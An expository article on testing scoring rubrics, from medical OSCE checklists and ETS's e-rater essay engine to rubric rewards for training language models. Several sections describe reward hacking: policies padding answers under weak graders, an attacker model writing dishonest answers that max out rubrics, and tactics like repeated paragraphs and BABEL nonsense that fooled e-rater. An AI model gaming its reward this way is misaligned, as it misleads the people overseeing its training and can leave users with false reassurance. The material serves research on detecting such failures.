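In an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), candidates move through timed stations, many with an actor who plays a patient. Examiners may score candidates with a checklist of actions, an overall rating of their performance, or both.

*OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (Hodges, Regehr and colleagues, 1999) reports the best-known case of a checklist failing to recognise experts. In the study, 14 clerks (medical students on clinical placements), 14 residents (doctors in specialist training) and 14 family physicians each conducted two 15-minute psychiatric interviews. The family physicians got the best overall ratings and the worst checklist scores.

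The usual explanation is that checklists reward thoroughness. A novice who doesn't recognise the problem asks about everything, whereas an experienced doctor asks fewer, better-aimed questions and so misses items on the list. Answers A and B in the fever example differ in much the same way. Similarly, the medical policies trained on a weighted sum gained coverage while their answers became less appropriate.

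There is little direct evidence for this explanation. In *The challenge of creating new OSCE measures*, Hodges, McNaughton and colleagues (2002) coded every utterance in videotaped interviews by groups of the same three kinds and sizes. Questions made up 76 per cent of the clerks' utterances and 67 per cent of the physicians', but the differences between groups were not robust. Only the pattern of summary statements differed significantly. About a third of all utterances were of other kinds, such as empathic comments, information and summaries. The researchers recommended giving credit for these, since checklists simply counted questions. By that account, the checklist's main fault was construct underrepresentation, because it had no items for much of what a good interviewer does.

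### How far the finding generalises

Two psychiatry stations and 42 people are a small basis for a general rule. Wood and Pugh (2019), in *Are rating scales really better than checklists*, tested that rule on 27 stations from three annual examinations for internal medicine residents, with 73 to 86 residents each year. Checklist scores and ratings rose equally with years of training in 13 stations. Only one station had ratings that rose while checklist scores did not.

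Neither score rose in about half the stations. Training made a difference in 10 of 12 structured oral stations, where residents had to gather information, reach a diagnosis and plan treatment, but in only 3 of 12 physical examination stations and none of the 3 communication stations. Wood and Pugh suggest that residents had learned many examination skills before the residency began. If scores don't rise with training, the groups may not differ on that skill, so a developer needs a reason to expect a difference before blaming the rubric.

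These results weaken the general claim against checklists but don't overturn the 1999 finding. The same examiner completed both forms, so one could influence the other. No practising physicians took part, and they were the group that had done worst on the checklist in 1999. The newer checklists also focused on the key features of each case instead of listing everything a candidate might do, and the stations were harder.

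A larger body of evidence also favours checklists more than their reputation suggests. Ilgen, Ma and colleagues (2015), in *A systematic review of validity evidence for checklists versus global rating scales*, found 45 studies that used both instruments in simulations, with a total of 1,819 trainees. The average correlation between the two scores was 0.76. By Wood and Pugh's count, 25 of the studies found no difference between the instruments, seven favoured rating scales and two favoured checklists. However, the same people completed both forms in 39 of the 45 studies, and nearly all the tasks were technical, such as surgery and endoscopy. The results may not apply to advising a frightened parent, which is more like a psychiatric interview than stitching a wound.

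Better performers could score lower on a rubric, but rubric designers shouldn't assume that this is the normal result. The risk seems greatest when a rubric uses a long list of actions to score an open-ended conversation. *Investigating disparity between global grades and checklist scores in OSCEs* (Pell, Homer and Fuller, 2015) reports that the main US medical licensing examination dropped its history-taking checklist because it did a poor job of distinguishing stronger candidates from weaker ones.

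### Items that separate one diagnosis from another

One remedy is to remove checklist items that any diligent candidate could complete without thinking. Yudkowsky, Park and colleagues (2014), in *Clinically Discriminating Checklists Versus Thoroughness Checklists*, started with six cases, each with a checklist of about 20 items. Four clinicians made shorter lists by picking out the items that help a doctor decide between competing diagnoses. The researchers then compared 155 fourth-year medical students' scores on the long and short lists.

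| Measure | Long list | Short list |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the actors' marking (kappa) | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Item discrimination | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| Internal consistency | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Generalisability | 0.504 | 0.533 |

Item discrimination is how well an item separates high scorers from low scorers, and internal consistency is how much the items agree with one another. The gain in consistency is surprising because shorter tests are usually less consistent. Generalisability, which is how well the scores would hold up under other conditions such as new cases, improved much less.

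Yudkowsky and colleagues found no significant overall difference in how relevant raters considered the items on the two lists, so a content vote like Lawshe's might have kept the items that weakened the scores. But all the students were in the same year, so the study doesn't show that experts would outscore novices on the short list. Consistency doesn't show coverage either, since a list with nothing about communication could be very consistent.

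The clinicians' question also applies to rubrics. For each criterion, we can ask whether the right answer to a similar case would fail it. Advice to see a doctor today suits a feverish two-month-old but not a lively six-year-old with a mild fever, while advice about fluids suits both. A policy could meet most of the ten fever criteria by giving the same paragraph for every feverish child, without judging the case.

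An examiner loses little by dropping an item that all candidates get right, but a policy can lose a skill once the reward stops crediting it. The developer should therefore keep routine criteria that matter, even if they fail this test, and reduce their combined weight.

### Comparing answers of known order

To run the same kind of test on a rubric, a developer needs pairs of answers in which one is known to be better for reasons other than its rubric score. A paediatrician can write a good answer and then make a copy with one fault, such as a missing referral or a false reassurance. Experts can also revise a model's draft and note what they improved. Answers from a strong model and a weak one are cheaper to collect, but the stronger model's answer won't always be better, so someone should read each pair. A panel can also rank answers by rating their overall quality without the rubric.

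If the better answer is always longer, a rubric can pass the test by rewarding length. Rewarding length no longer helps if the better answer is shorter in half the pairs. The set should also include pairs of good answers that are close in quality, because separating a careful answer from nonsense shows very little about a rubric.

The developer then scores every answer and sorts the pairs by whether their scores match the known order, reverse it or tie. The next table does this for the invented fever answers, with the known order set by the paediatricians' target values. The reweighted rubric drops the disclaimer and gives triage, accuracy and home care their target proportions.

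| Better answer / worse answer | Target values | Original rubric | Reweighted rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| A / B | 0.90 / 0.38 | 0.50 / 0.70, reversal | 0.87 / 0.20, correct |
| A, buried / B | 0.65 / 0.38 | 0.50 / 0.70, reversal | 0.87 / 0.20, correct |
| A / A, buried | 0.90 / 0.65 | 0.50 / 0.50, tie | 0.87 / 0.87, tie |

When the worse answer scores higher, the developer should list the criteria that put it ahead and check the grader's verdicts on them. The reversals here come from the weights, since reweighting removes them. When two answers tie, the developer should write down why one is better, then look for a criterion that mentions that reason. The last pair stays tied because no criterion covers relevance or clarity.

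A single accuracy figure would hide this. The reweighted rubric orders two of the three pairs correctly, and with a hundred easy pairs added it could score 99 per cent while still failing to measure clarity. Results for close pairs should therefore be reported separately. Clinical examiners see a similar effect when they change item weights. In *Shining a spotlight on scoring in the OSCE*, Homer, Fuller and Hallam (2020) found that simpler weights changed the result for only 3 per cent of candidates, but they estimate that this was about 30 per cent of those near the pass mark.

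### Telling excellent answers from good ones

Close pairs at the top of the range matter especially in training. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, explain why with a standard result about reinforcement learning that penalises a policy for drifting from its starting model. If $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ is the starting model's probability of giving answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $r$ is the reward, the ideal trained policy is

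$$\pi_r(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where a smaller $\beta$ means a weaker penalty. Training multiplies each answer's probability by an amount that grows exponentially with its reward. Let $u$ be an answer's rank by reward among the starting model's answers, from 0 to 1, and let $q(u)$ be its rank by true quality. If the reward itself is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average true quality after training is

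$$\bar q = \frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\, e^{u/\beta}\, du}{\int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\, du}$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the top tenth of answers by reward carries 63 per cent of the weight, and the bottom half carries less than 1 per cent. Applying the formula to several kinds of error gives these results:

| Error in the reward | Average true quality after training |
|---|---|
| None | 0.90 |
| Worse half of answers in reverse order | 0.90 |
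| Best tenth in reverse order | 0.89 |
| Better half in reverse order | 0.60 |
| Worst tenth placed above all the others | 0.37 |

Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that reward hacking comes mainly from errors among high-quality answers. The first four rows support their view that mistakes among poor answers hardly matter. But confusion confined to the best tenth causes little loss here, and can never cause a loss of more than 0.10 on this scale. The exponential weight goes to answers with high *rewards*, whether or not they are good, so ranking a bad answer at the top does far more harm than swapping two excellent ones. The formula also leaves out ties, which are common with rubrics.

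To fix this, they build rubrics by comparing strong answers. GPT-4.1 first writes a rubric from the prompt alone. They then score a pool of answers and have the model identify what distinguishes the top two and turn the differences into new or revised criteria. They repeat this cycle. In one case, two strong answers about a patient with serious symptoms tied until the model added a criterion for saying that urgent imaging is needed to confirm the diagnosis, and only one answer met it.

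Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested the rubrics by comparing the rubrics' preferences with GPT-4.1's own on 1,000 prompts. The weak pairs came from Qwen3-8B-Base, the model they were about to train, and the strong pairs from Qwen3-8B, a more capable version. They counted ties as errors. The last two columns show the win rate against Qwen3-8B and the HealthBench score of each policy trained on medical prompts.

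| Source of the rubric | Agreement, strong pairs (%) | Agreement, weak pairs (%) | Wins after training (%) | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 40.3 | 66.2 | 21.7 | 0.300 |
| One pair of good answers | 42.2 | 67.9 | 22.4 | 0.291 |
| One pair of great answers | 45.8 | 66.7 | 26.5 | 0.316 |
| Four pairs of great answers | 49.2 | 68.9 | 31.4 | 0.335 |
| Four pairs of great, diverse answers | 47.9 | 69.8 | 34.4 | 0.351 |

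The first rubrics were much less reliable on strong pairs than on weak ones, so the reward may become a poorer guide as a policy improves. The 40.3 per cent accuracy on strong pairs counts both ties and reversals as errors, so it doesn't mean that the rubric did worse than a coin toss. If 30 per cent of the strong pairs had tied, for example, the rubric would have ordered 58 per cent of the others correctly.

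Rubrics with higher agreement on strong pairs mostly produced better policies, but the rubrics with the highest agreement did not produce the best one. The 1.3-point gap is small enough to be due to chance. In longer training runs, policies trained on the initial rubrics or on rubrics refined with one pair peaked early and then declined quickly. Policies trained on rubrics refined with four diverse pairs also declined, but much later.

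GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and judged the answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues used the same model for both so that differing preferences between writer and judge would not affect the comparison, but a facet GPT-4.1 overlooks could then be missing from both the rubrics and the judgments. The HealthBench gains are better evidence because physicians wrote those criteria. The method also has no label showing which of the top two answers is better, and relies on the model to determine which differences matter.

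The model's changes suggest that this method tends to miss problems with communication and scope. In the medical rubrics, the most common kind of change, 16.7 per cent of the total, was to require explicit statements or justifications. Only 0.5 per cent concerned communication quality or tone, and 1.8 per cent set limits on scope. Comparing strong answers evidently sharpened the rubrics' content requirements, but it probably wouldn't have added the criteria for relevance and clarity that the fever rubric lacked.

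### Why a correct ranking does not make a rubric safe to optimise

A rubric can rank whole models correctly while misjudging a large share of individual answers. Suppose it scores the better model's answer higher on 55 per cent of prompts and the worse model's higher on the rest. Over 5,000 independent prompts, the better model will almost certainly win more comparisons, since the expected lead of 500 is about seven standard deviations from an even split. But GRPO trains on the scores of individual answers rather than on that average, so if the errors in the other 45 per cent follow a pattern, such as rewarding padding, training will push the policy towards it.

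Correct rankings may also depend on a correlation that training destroys. Existing models that give sounder advice may also give more complete advice, so a rubric that measures only completeness would rank them in the right order. But a policy trained on that rubric can learn to give more complete advice without giving sounder advice, and a higher score would then no longer indicate sounder advice.

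Known-order pairs share this weakness when all the answers come from people or models that were not trained on the rubric. Such a set may contain nothing like the bloated answers that the medical policies wrote after training on a weighted sum. A rubric can order every pair in the set correctly and still give its highest score to a kind of answer that the set doesn't include.

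## Trying to earn a high score with poor work

Finding bad answers that a rubric scores highly takes a deliberate search. When computers began to mark essays, testing companies and their critics wrote bad essays on purpose to see which would score well.

### How an essay engine predicts a human score

Educational Testing Service (ETS) runs the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), which many American graduate schools use in admissions. It has marked essays with an engine called e-rater since 1999. Engines of this kind learn from human grades, as Ben-Simon and Bennett describe. People grade a sample of up to several hundred essays, a program finds the features and weights that best predict their grades, and the developers check the result on a second graded sample. For e-rater the prediction is a weighted sum,

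$$\hat s = b_0 + \sum_j b_j f_j$$

where $f_j$ is the value of feature $j$ in the essay and $b_j$ is its weight.

*The Research Foundation for the GRE® revised General Test* (Wendler and Bridgeman, 2014), a collection of ETS studies, lists 11 e-rater features. Nine concern the quality of the writing, such as grammar, style and organisation, and two compare the essay's vocabulary with that of other essays on the same topic. The measurements are simpler than their names suggest. According to *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (Perelman, 2020), e-rater measures vocabulary by the rarity and length of the words, and organisation and development by the number of paragraph-like units and their average length.

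A version of e-rater without the two topic features had no information about an essay's topic, but it predicted a human marker's score about as well as a second marker could. On GRE essays that argue for a position, its scores had a correlation of 0.79 with a human marker's, while two human markers' scores had a correlation of 0.74 with each other. On essays that assess somebody else's argument, the figures were 0.76 and 0.79.

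The ETS researchers inferred that human markers gave little weight to content. But people who think clearly about a question may also write longer essays with fewer errors, in which case the features would predict the markers' scores even if the markers cared mostly about content. Perelman compares the features to a house full of books. The owner is probably well read, but anyone can buy books without reading them.

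E-rater's scores were less closely related than a human marker's to the quality of writing done outside the test. ETS collected coursework from about 1,700 prospective graduate students and had trained raters grade it. These grades correlated at 0.31 with one human marker's scores on the test essays and at 0.24 with e-rater's. Fitting e-rater's weights to human scores may also have increased the influence of essay length. *Construct Validity of e-rater in Scoring TOEFL Essays* (Attali, 2007) found that a version with equal weights was just as reliable but less closely related to length.

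*Evaluating the Construct-Coverage of the e-rater Scoring Engine* (Quinlan, Higgins and Wolff, 2009) pointed to the same weakness. It reported that e-rater's features captured low-level aspects of writing, such as sentence complexity, vocabulary and conventions, and recommended that ETS develop measures of content and organisation. Yet when the researchers mapped the features to six traits of good writing, including ideas, organisation and voice, every trait had at least one feature. A check for traits with no features would have passed e-rater, just as it would pass the single accuracy criterion in the fever rubric.

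### Writers who set out to mislead the engine

ETS invited its critics to attack e-rater before using it on the GRE. Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001), in *Stumping E-Rater*, concluded that e-rater could fail if it were the only grader of an important exam. Wendler and Bridgeman's collection describes the study. The researchers told writing experts how e-rater worked, including which cue words it looked for. They asked each expert to write essays that it would score higher than they deserved and essays that it would score lower, and to give their reasons. The 27 participants wrote 63 essays on four topics, which were graded by e-rater and by two trained readers who did not know the writers' intentions.

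| Measure of agreement | Two human readers | e-rater and a reader |
|---|---|---|
| Same score | 52% | 34% |
| Within one point, on a six-point scale | 92% | 65% |
| Correlation | 0.82 | 0.42 and 0.37 |

In the study of prospective students, e-rater's score had been within one point of a human reader's on 93 per cent of essays. Agreement between human readers also fell on the attackers' essays, from 99 to 92 per cent, but far less than e-rater's agreement with them did. E-rater had learned which features go with good writing in essays that people write for human readers, and the attackers wrote essays in which those features no longer went with good writing.

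Of 30 essays meant to score too high, 26 did. Six of those scored only half a point above the readers' average, which is within ordinary disagreement between readers, so a stricter count is 20 of 30. Three scored three points or more above it. The most effective tactic was to repeat the same paragraphs several times, word for word or with a reworded first sentence. Rambling and faulty logic also worked when the writer used relevant words and complex sentences.

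Only 10 of the 24 essays meant to score too low did so. It was evidently easier to add features that earn credit to a bad essay than to keep them out of a good one. Training pushes a policy only toward higher scores, so the easier manipulation is the relevant one for reward models.

### Essays without meaning

Defenders of automated scoring replied that experts could fool the engines but students could not. Perelman, a former director of writing programmes at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tested this in 2014 with the BABEL Generator, a program he and three undergraduates built over four weekly meetings. It takes one to three keywords and produces grammatical nonsense full of long, rare words, such as "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration."

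Perelman submitted the output to a practice website where e-rater marked GRE essays without a human reader. Of the 38 scores listed in *BABEL Generator*, sixteen were 6, the top mark, eighteen were 5 and four were 4. The four essays that scored 4 were all shorter than 540 words, and no essay shorter than 890 words scored 6. He had lengthened most of them by shuffling together the paragraphs of two essays made from the same keywords. One further essay got no score because, at 1,071 words, it was too long for the engine.

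ETS repeated the experiment on a larger scale. For *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018) generated 106,239 such essays for five writing tasks. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or a 5 and raised no warning on any of them. A 2016 version with new features for coherence and grammar gave somewhat lower scores on some tasks, but Cahill and colleagues still considered the scores much higher than the essays deserved.

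### Flags and second readers

One of the two kinds of safeguard that ETS added is a set of flags that detect essays e-rater should not mark, such as those that repeat themselves or stray from the topic. In a test on GRE essays, the flags caught 96 per cent of the position essays and 93 per cent of the argument essays that human markers had given a zero.

Cahill and colleagues then built a flag for BABEL essays. It separated 21,851 of them from 19,409 genuine essays without a mistake. It also flagged 90 of 434,656 real examination essays, according to their results table, and human markers had given all but one of those 90 a score of 1 or less. These results show only that the flag recognises BABEL's style. The program uses such rare words that its values for word rarity don't overlap with those of genuine essays. A more general measure, based on whether an essay's words are related in meaning,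 separated the two groups well on four tasks, but the groups' values overlapped considerably on the fifth. Perelman objects that the flag would miss a student who pads an essay and memorises rare words.

Human marking was the stronger safeguard. Wendler and Bridgeman describe a rule under which a human marked every GRE essay and e-rater only checked the mark. If the two disagreed, a second human read the essay, and the final score came from the human marks alone. An essay that fooled e-rater could therefore gain only another reading. By 2020, according to an ETS web page that Perelman quotes, the final score was the average of the human and e-rater scores when the two closely agreed. Under that rule, an inflated e-rater score can raise the final score if it is still close enough to the human score to count as agreement.

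Usually nobody checks the scores that a rubric reward gives, because each stage of training produces thousands of answers, too many for anyone to read. The developer therefore has to find the rubric's weak points before training.

### Whether the defence survives training

Cahill and colleagues defend e-rater by arguing that "no student is likely to generate such incoherent text" in an examination. They cite some evidence from an earlier ETS experiment, in which 80 to 90 per cent of GRE essays kept the same score after up to 5 per cent of their words were replaced with longer, rarer synonyms. A candidate who only memorises a list of impressive words would therefore gain little.

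But some real candidates seem to have found a method that worked. On essays from mainland China, e-rater's scores exceeded human scores by more than half a standard deviation, while essays from Taiwan showed no such gap. Perelman quotes ETS researchers who suggested that coaching schools in mainland China had students memorise long, well-formed passages, which a human marker would recognise as slightly off topic. This explanation is unproven, but the gap led ETS to adopt the rule that kept e-rater out of the final score.

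The defence concerns how often bad high-scoring work turns up, and training changes that frequency. Suppose a share $p$ of the untrained policy's answers exploit a gap and score higher than all the others by $d$. Under the formula for the ideal trained policy from the previous section, their share after training is

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{d/\beta}}{1-p+p\,e^{d/\beta}}$$

where a smaller $\beta$ again means a weaker penalty for drift. Take one exploit in 10,000 answers and a lead of 0.5:

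| $\beta$ | Share of exploits after training |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 1.5% |
| 0.05 | 69% |

A real run has to sample an exploit before it can reinforce it. A run of 300 steps, with 32 prompts per step and 16 answers per prompt, samples 153,600 answers. At the starting rate, about 15 of them would be exploits, and each exploit would get an advantage of nearly four if the other answers to the same prompt had tied scores.

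The defence probably still holds for pure nonsense, because a competent language model would almost never produce a BABEL essay by chance. It fails for ordinary faults such as padding or false reassurance, which policies already produce and can increase a little at a time. Language models now mark essays too, and *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?* (Walsh and Ivan, 2026) tests how much irrelevant features affect their scores. But even a grader that detects a fault has no basis for deducting points if the rubric doesn't mention it.

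### Testing a rubric with paired edits

ETS turned these attacks into a test procedure, patented as *Systems and Methods for Evaluating Susceptibility of Automated Scoring Engines* (Higgins, Bejar and colleagues, 2019). The procedure scores a set of responses and then transforms them to see how easily a tactic misleads the engine. A related ETS study lengthened short answers, copied words from the question into them and added general academic words. The effects differed greatly among three engines, and the researchers concluded that nobody could predict an engine's weakness from its design alone.

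For a rubric reward, a developer can start from answers that the policy has actually written and have experts prepare three new versions of each:

- a harmful edit, which makes the answer worse but leaves every criterion that it met still met;
- a helpful edit, which makes the answer better but meets no new criterion;
- a paraphrase, which changes the wording and nothing else.

The editors need to see the rubric, just as the writers who tried to fool e-rater needed a description of how it worked. Other experts, who have not seen the rubric, should confirm that each edit changes the quality in the intended direction. The grader then scores all the versions, and the developer compares the average score change from each kind of edit with that from paraphrasing. The ProRubric researchers also compared their edits with a paraphrase.

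With a perfect grader, neither kind of edit would change the score, because the edits are designed to leave every verdict the same. Most of the evidence therefore comes from whether experts can write such edits. If an expert can make an answer seriously worse without failing a criterion, the rubric has a gap, and the edit shows where it is. If several experts try to damage one facet and can't do so without failing a criterion, that is good evidence that the rubric covers the facet. If a harmful edit that fails no criterion still lowers the score, the actual grader is applying standards that aren't in the rubric, and a different grader might not apply them.

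In the invented case of the feverish two-month-old, one set of edits starts from a draft that tells the parent to have the baby seen today, names the danger signs, gives the right fever threshold, mentions fluids and clothing, and includes the disclaimer. The draft meets six of the ten criteria. But it puts the urgent advice last, so the paediatricians give it 0.4 for clarity and 0.8 for relevance.

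The harmful edit adds one sentence after the urgent advice: "A baby who is feeding and smiling is very unlikely to be seriously ill." This is false reassurance for a baby this young, and it gives the parent a reason to wait. The panel lowers both triage and accuracy from 1 to 0.6. The rubric's only accuracy criterion concerns the fever threshold, which the response still states correctly. The helpful edit moves the advice to see a doctor to the first line, which raises clarity to 1.

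| Version | Panel's value | Criteria met | Rubric score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 0.81 | 6 | 0.60 |
| Paraphrase | 0.81 | 6 | 0.60 |
| False reassurance added | 0.57 | 6 | 0.60 |
| Urgent advice moved to the top | 0.87 | 6 | 0.60 |
| False reassurance added, with tips on rest and room temperature | 0.62 | 8 | 0.80 |

The last row combines the harmful edit with two easy criteria. In training, that version would outscore both the draft and the improved answer, although a parent who reads it may stay at home.

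A real grader would not return exactly 0.60 every time. Suppose it changes one verdict in one of every ten edited answers, so single scores have a standard deviation of about 0.03. With twenty answers edited in each way, the difference in average effect between an edit and a paraphrase has a standard error of about 0.01. The developer could then treat an average difference of less than 0.02 as no difference. A drop as large as the panel's 0.24 would be easy to see if it appeared in the rubric scores.

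A developer who finds this gap should add a criterion that covers any statement that weakens the urgent advice. A criterion that only forbids telling parents that smiling babies are well would catch this sentence, but it would be too narrow, like the BABEL flag, because the policy could learn to offer some other false reassurance. The experts should then try to get around the broader criterion with new edits.

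### Rubrics for questions with no honest answer

A language model can attack rubrics at a scale that human writers can't match. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses one to test rubrics written by other models. Each of its 169 tasks has a small set of documents and a question that presses for a conclusion the documents can't support. The evidence may be too thin, credible sources may conflict, or the question may have a false premise, and an honest answer has to say so. For each task, a certificate lists what an honest answer must include and which claims would be unsupported.

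One question requires a single percentage for the probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain Covid-19 outcomes. The documents report no trials of prevention and give no such figure. A model wrote a 100-point rubric that awarded 20 points for answering "0.0%", on the reasoning that no trials means no chance, and 15 for not hedging. An attacker that gave this answer scored 100, while the honest answer scored 36.

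The test has four steps. A model writes a rubric from the question and documents, without any hint that the task is impossible. Claude Opus 5 reads the rubric and writes an answer intended to score as high as possible. Claude Haiku 4.5 grades this answer and a fixed honest one. A separate call to Claude Opus 5, the oracle, then checks the attacker's answer against the certificate. The rubric counts as exploited if the attacker's answer scores at least as high as the honest one and violates the certificate.

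On 150 tasks, the attacker exploited between 8 and 26 per cent of the rubrics, depending on which of eleven models had written them. On 45 hard tasks, which Qin and colleagues chose because earlier rubrics had failed on them, the range was 36 to 98 per cent. A generic rubric, included for comparison, rewarded decisive, well-cited answers and penalised hedging. The attacker exploited it on 64 per cent of the hard tasks, and exploited the rubrics from seven of the eleven models more often than that. Qin and colleagues suggest that the attacker can tell from a criterion such as "report the score" exactly which false claim to make. Specific criteria, which make grading easier, can therefore also make a rubric easier to exploit if its writer has misunderstood the task.

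Telling the models to reward faithful use of the evidence helped only partly. The rate on the hard tasks fell from 36 to 22 per cent for Opus 5, from 42 to 36 for GPT-5.6-sol and from 67 to 49 for Sonnet 5. Only Sonnet 5's drop was larger than chance would easily explain. Chance differences between rubrics also matter. When Opus 4.8 wrote six rubrics for each of the 45 hard tasks, the attacker exploited some but not all of the six on 27 tasks.

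These percentages depend heavily on the oracle, the model that checks the certificates. Qin and colleagues kept 45 rubrics, answers and scores fixed and changed only the oracle. The exploitation rate was 33 per cent with Opus 5, 67 per cent with Gemini-3.8-flash and 76 per cent with GPT-5.6-sol. The other two models also flagged all 15 answers that Opus 5 flagged, so a third looks like a reasonable minimum, but errors in the shared certificates could affect even that figure. One author checked all the certificates. Rubrics written directly from the certificates were never exploited in 45 attempts, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the oracle used the same certificates to define a violation.

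The comparison with the honest answer adds little to the test. Across 2,100 trials with full records, the oracle found 522 violations, and only eight of those answers scored below the honest one. The attacker tailored its answer to the rubric, but whoever wrote the honest answer had not seen it. A fairer test would have a second writer aim for the highest-scoring honest answer possible. If that answer still scored lower, the rubric would clearly reward dishonesty.

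Qin and colleagues also ran a test without an attacker, which bears on the defence that nobody writes this way. For 18 of the hard tasks, Sonnet wrote five answers without seeing the rubric, and the researchers chose the best one using a rubric written by Opus. In 13 tasks at least one of the five answers was honest, and the chosen answer was never dishonest. In the other five tasks all the answers were dishonest. Choosing by rubric therefore gave a dishonest answer in 28 per cent of tasks, compared with 44 per cent for choosing at random.

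The rubrics therefore worked well for choosing among five ordinary answers, even though a determined attacker could exploit them. Training begins with a similar choice but repeats it for hundreds of steps, and each update makes the next answers less ordinary. Qin and colleagues did not train a policy on their rubrics, so it is unknown how soon one would start to write like the attacker.

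## Separating grader error from missing criteria

Grader error can inflate the reward even when the rubric is complete. Suppose the paediatricians fill every gap in the fever rubric, but a lenient grader still counts a disclaimer as advice to have the baby seen today. The policy learns to write disclaimers, and its score rises without any change in its advice.

A developer should rule out grader error before concluding that a rubric is missing a criterion. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of faulty graders and answer-checking programs and draws a similar distinction between wrong verdicts and badly chosen criteria.

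To separate grader error from missing criteria, a more careful grader can mark the same answers on the same rubric. Suppose the training grader's average score rises from 0.40 to 0.70 while the careful grader's rises from 0.38 to 0.45. The gap between the two has widened by 0.23, and that part of the training grader's gain is grader error. Whether the other 0.07 reflects better advice depends on what the rubric covers.

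### Two graders, one rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues built their study around this comparison. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on about 12,500 medical prompts and about 19,800 science prompts, once with a weak grader and once with a strong one in each field. A panel of three frontier models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6), which never supplied the reward, then graded the trained models' answers against the same rubrics. Since the answers, criteria and weights were identical, any gap between the training grader's score and the panel's came from the graders.

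To track false credit, they compared checkpoints 25 training steps apart on 300 test prompts. The exploitation rate is the share, by weight, of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject:

$$\text{Exploitation rate}(t) = \frac{\sum_{i,k} w_{ik}\, N_{ik}^{(t)}\, J_{ik}^{(t)}}{\sum_{i,k} w_{ik}\, N_{ik}^{(t)}}$$

Here $w_{ik}$ is the weight of criterion $k$ for prompt $i$. The indicator $N_{ik}^{(t)}$ is 1 if the training grader credits the criterion at checkpoint $t$ but not at the previous one, and $J_{ik}^{(t)}$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects that credit. If a policy gains three new credits with weights of 9, 6 and 5, and the whole panel rejects the one with weight 6, the rate is 6/20, or 30 per cent.

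In the next table, the middle columns give shares of all verdicts on the untrained model's answers, compared with the panel's majority vote.

| Training grader | Field | Wrongly credited | Wrongly rejected | Exploitation rate in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Medicine | 10.3% | 6.8% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Science | 19.8% | 4.4% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
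| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | Medicine | 4.8% | 3.2% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | Science | 5.5% | 2.4% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Under the weak grader, the training reward climbed steeply while the panel's score levelled off. In medicine, exploitation rose similarly in policies with two and four times as many parameters. The weak grader wrongly credited only about one medical criterion in ten before training, yet 39 per cent of the first new credits were false. A grader's average error rate is therefore a poor predictor of how many of the credits reinforced by training are false.

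The exploitation rate can exaggerate a trend, because it also rises when real improvements become rarer. If false new credits stayed at 39 while true ones fell from 61 to 30, the rate would rise from 39 to 57 per cent. This probably doesn't fully explain the rise under the weak grader, since the rate did not rise under the strong one. HealthBench scores also diverged. The medical policy trained with the weak grader peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong grader ended at 0.316.

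The panel makes mistakes too. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared the graders with medical and science experts on a separate set of answers, the strong grader matched the experts about as well as the panel members did. Some of the 15 to 21 per cent of credits that the panel rejected may therefore have been right. The difference between the weak and strong graders is better supported than the exact rate for either.

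### Three recurring mistakes

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 false credits from the four runs. One language model described why each verdict was wrong, and another sorted the descriptions into three groups. The fever examples here are invented:

- In 36.0 per cent of cases, the answer met only part of a compound criterion. The criterion requires the danger signs and the advice to call an ambulance, and the answer gives only the signs.
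- In 34.6 per cent, the grader treated something unstated as if the answer had stated it. The answer mentions that young babies have weak immune systems, and the grader credits it with urging a visit today.
- In 29.4 per cent, the grader matched too loosely. The answer discusses fever in general, and the grader accepts this as the threshold for a two-month-old.

The weak grader made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the mix of mistake types was nearly the same for both and stayed stable during training. Clearer criteria should therefore help with either grader. Some leniency came from the instructions, which told every grader, including the panel, that an answer needs only one item from a list introduced by "such as", "for example" or "including". If a rubric writer uses "including" but means every item, comparing graders won't expose the problem, because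 they all follow the same instruction.

### A stopping signal from the policy itself

Regrading every checkpoint with three frontier models is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues also propose the self-internalization gap, which uses only the policy's own probabilities. They gave the policy the rubric in its instructions and had it write ten answers to each of 300 prompts. They then computed how likely the same policy was to write each answer with and without the rubric:

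$$\Delta = \text{average}\left(\ell^{\text{prompt}} - \ell^{\text{rubric}}\right)$$

The two terms are the answer's average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word), first given the prompt alone and then given both the prompt and the rubric. The gap is normally negative, and it moves towards zero as the policy learns to write the same kind of answer without the rubric as it would with it.

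In each of the four runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 or higher, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The weak grader's reward was highest at or near the end, so it did not indicate that training should stop earlier. In medical runs with three sizes of policy, stopping at the gap's peak worked slightly better than stopping at the training reward's peak. It left the panel score at most 0.13 per cent below its best, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 per cent.

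The gap can't reveal missing criteria, because it is calculated from the rubric. A policy that had fully learned a rubric that has no criterion for relevance could bring the gap close to zero and still ramble. This fits the finding that judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model even when the strong grader had supplied the reward.

### Biases planted in a grader

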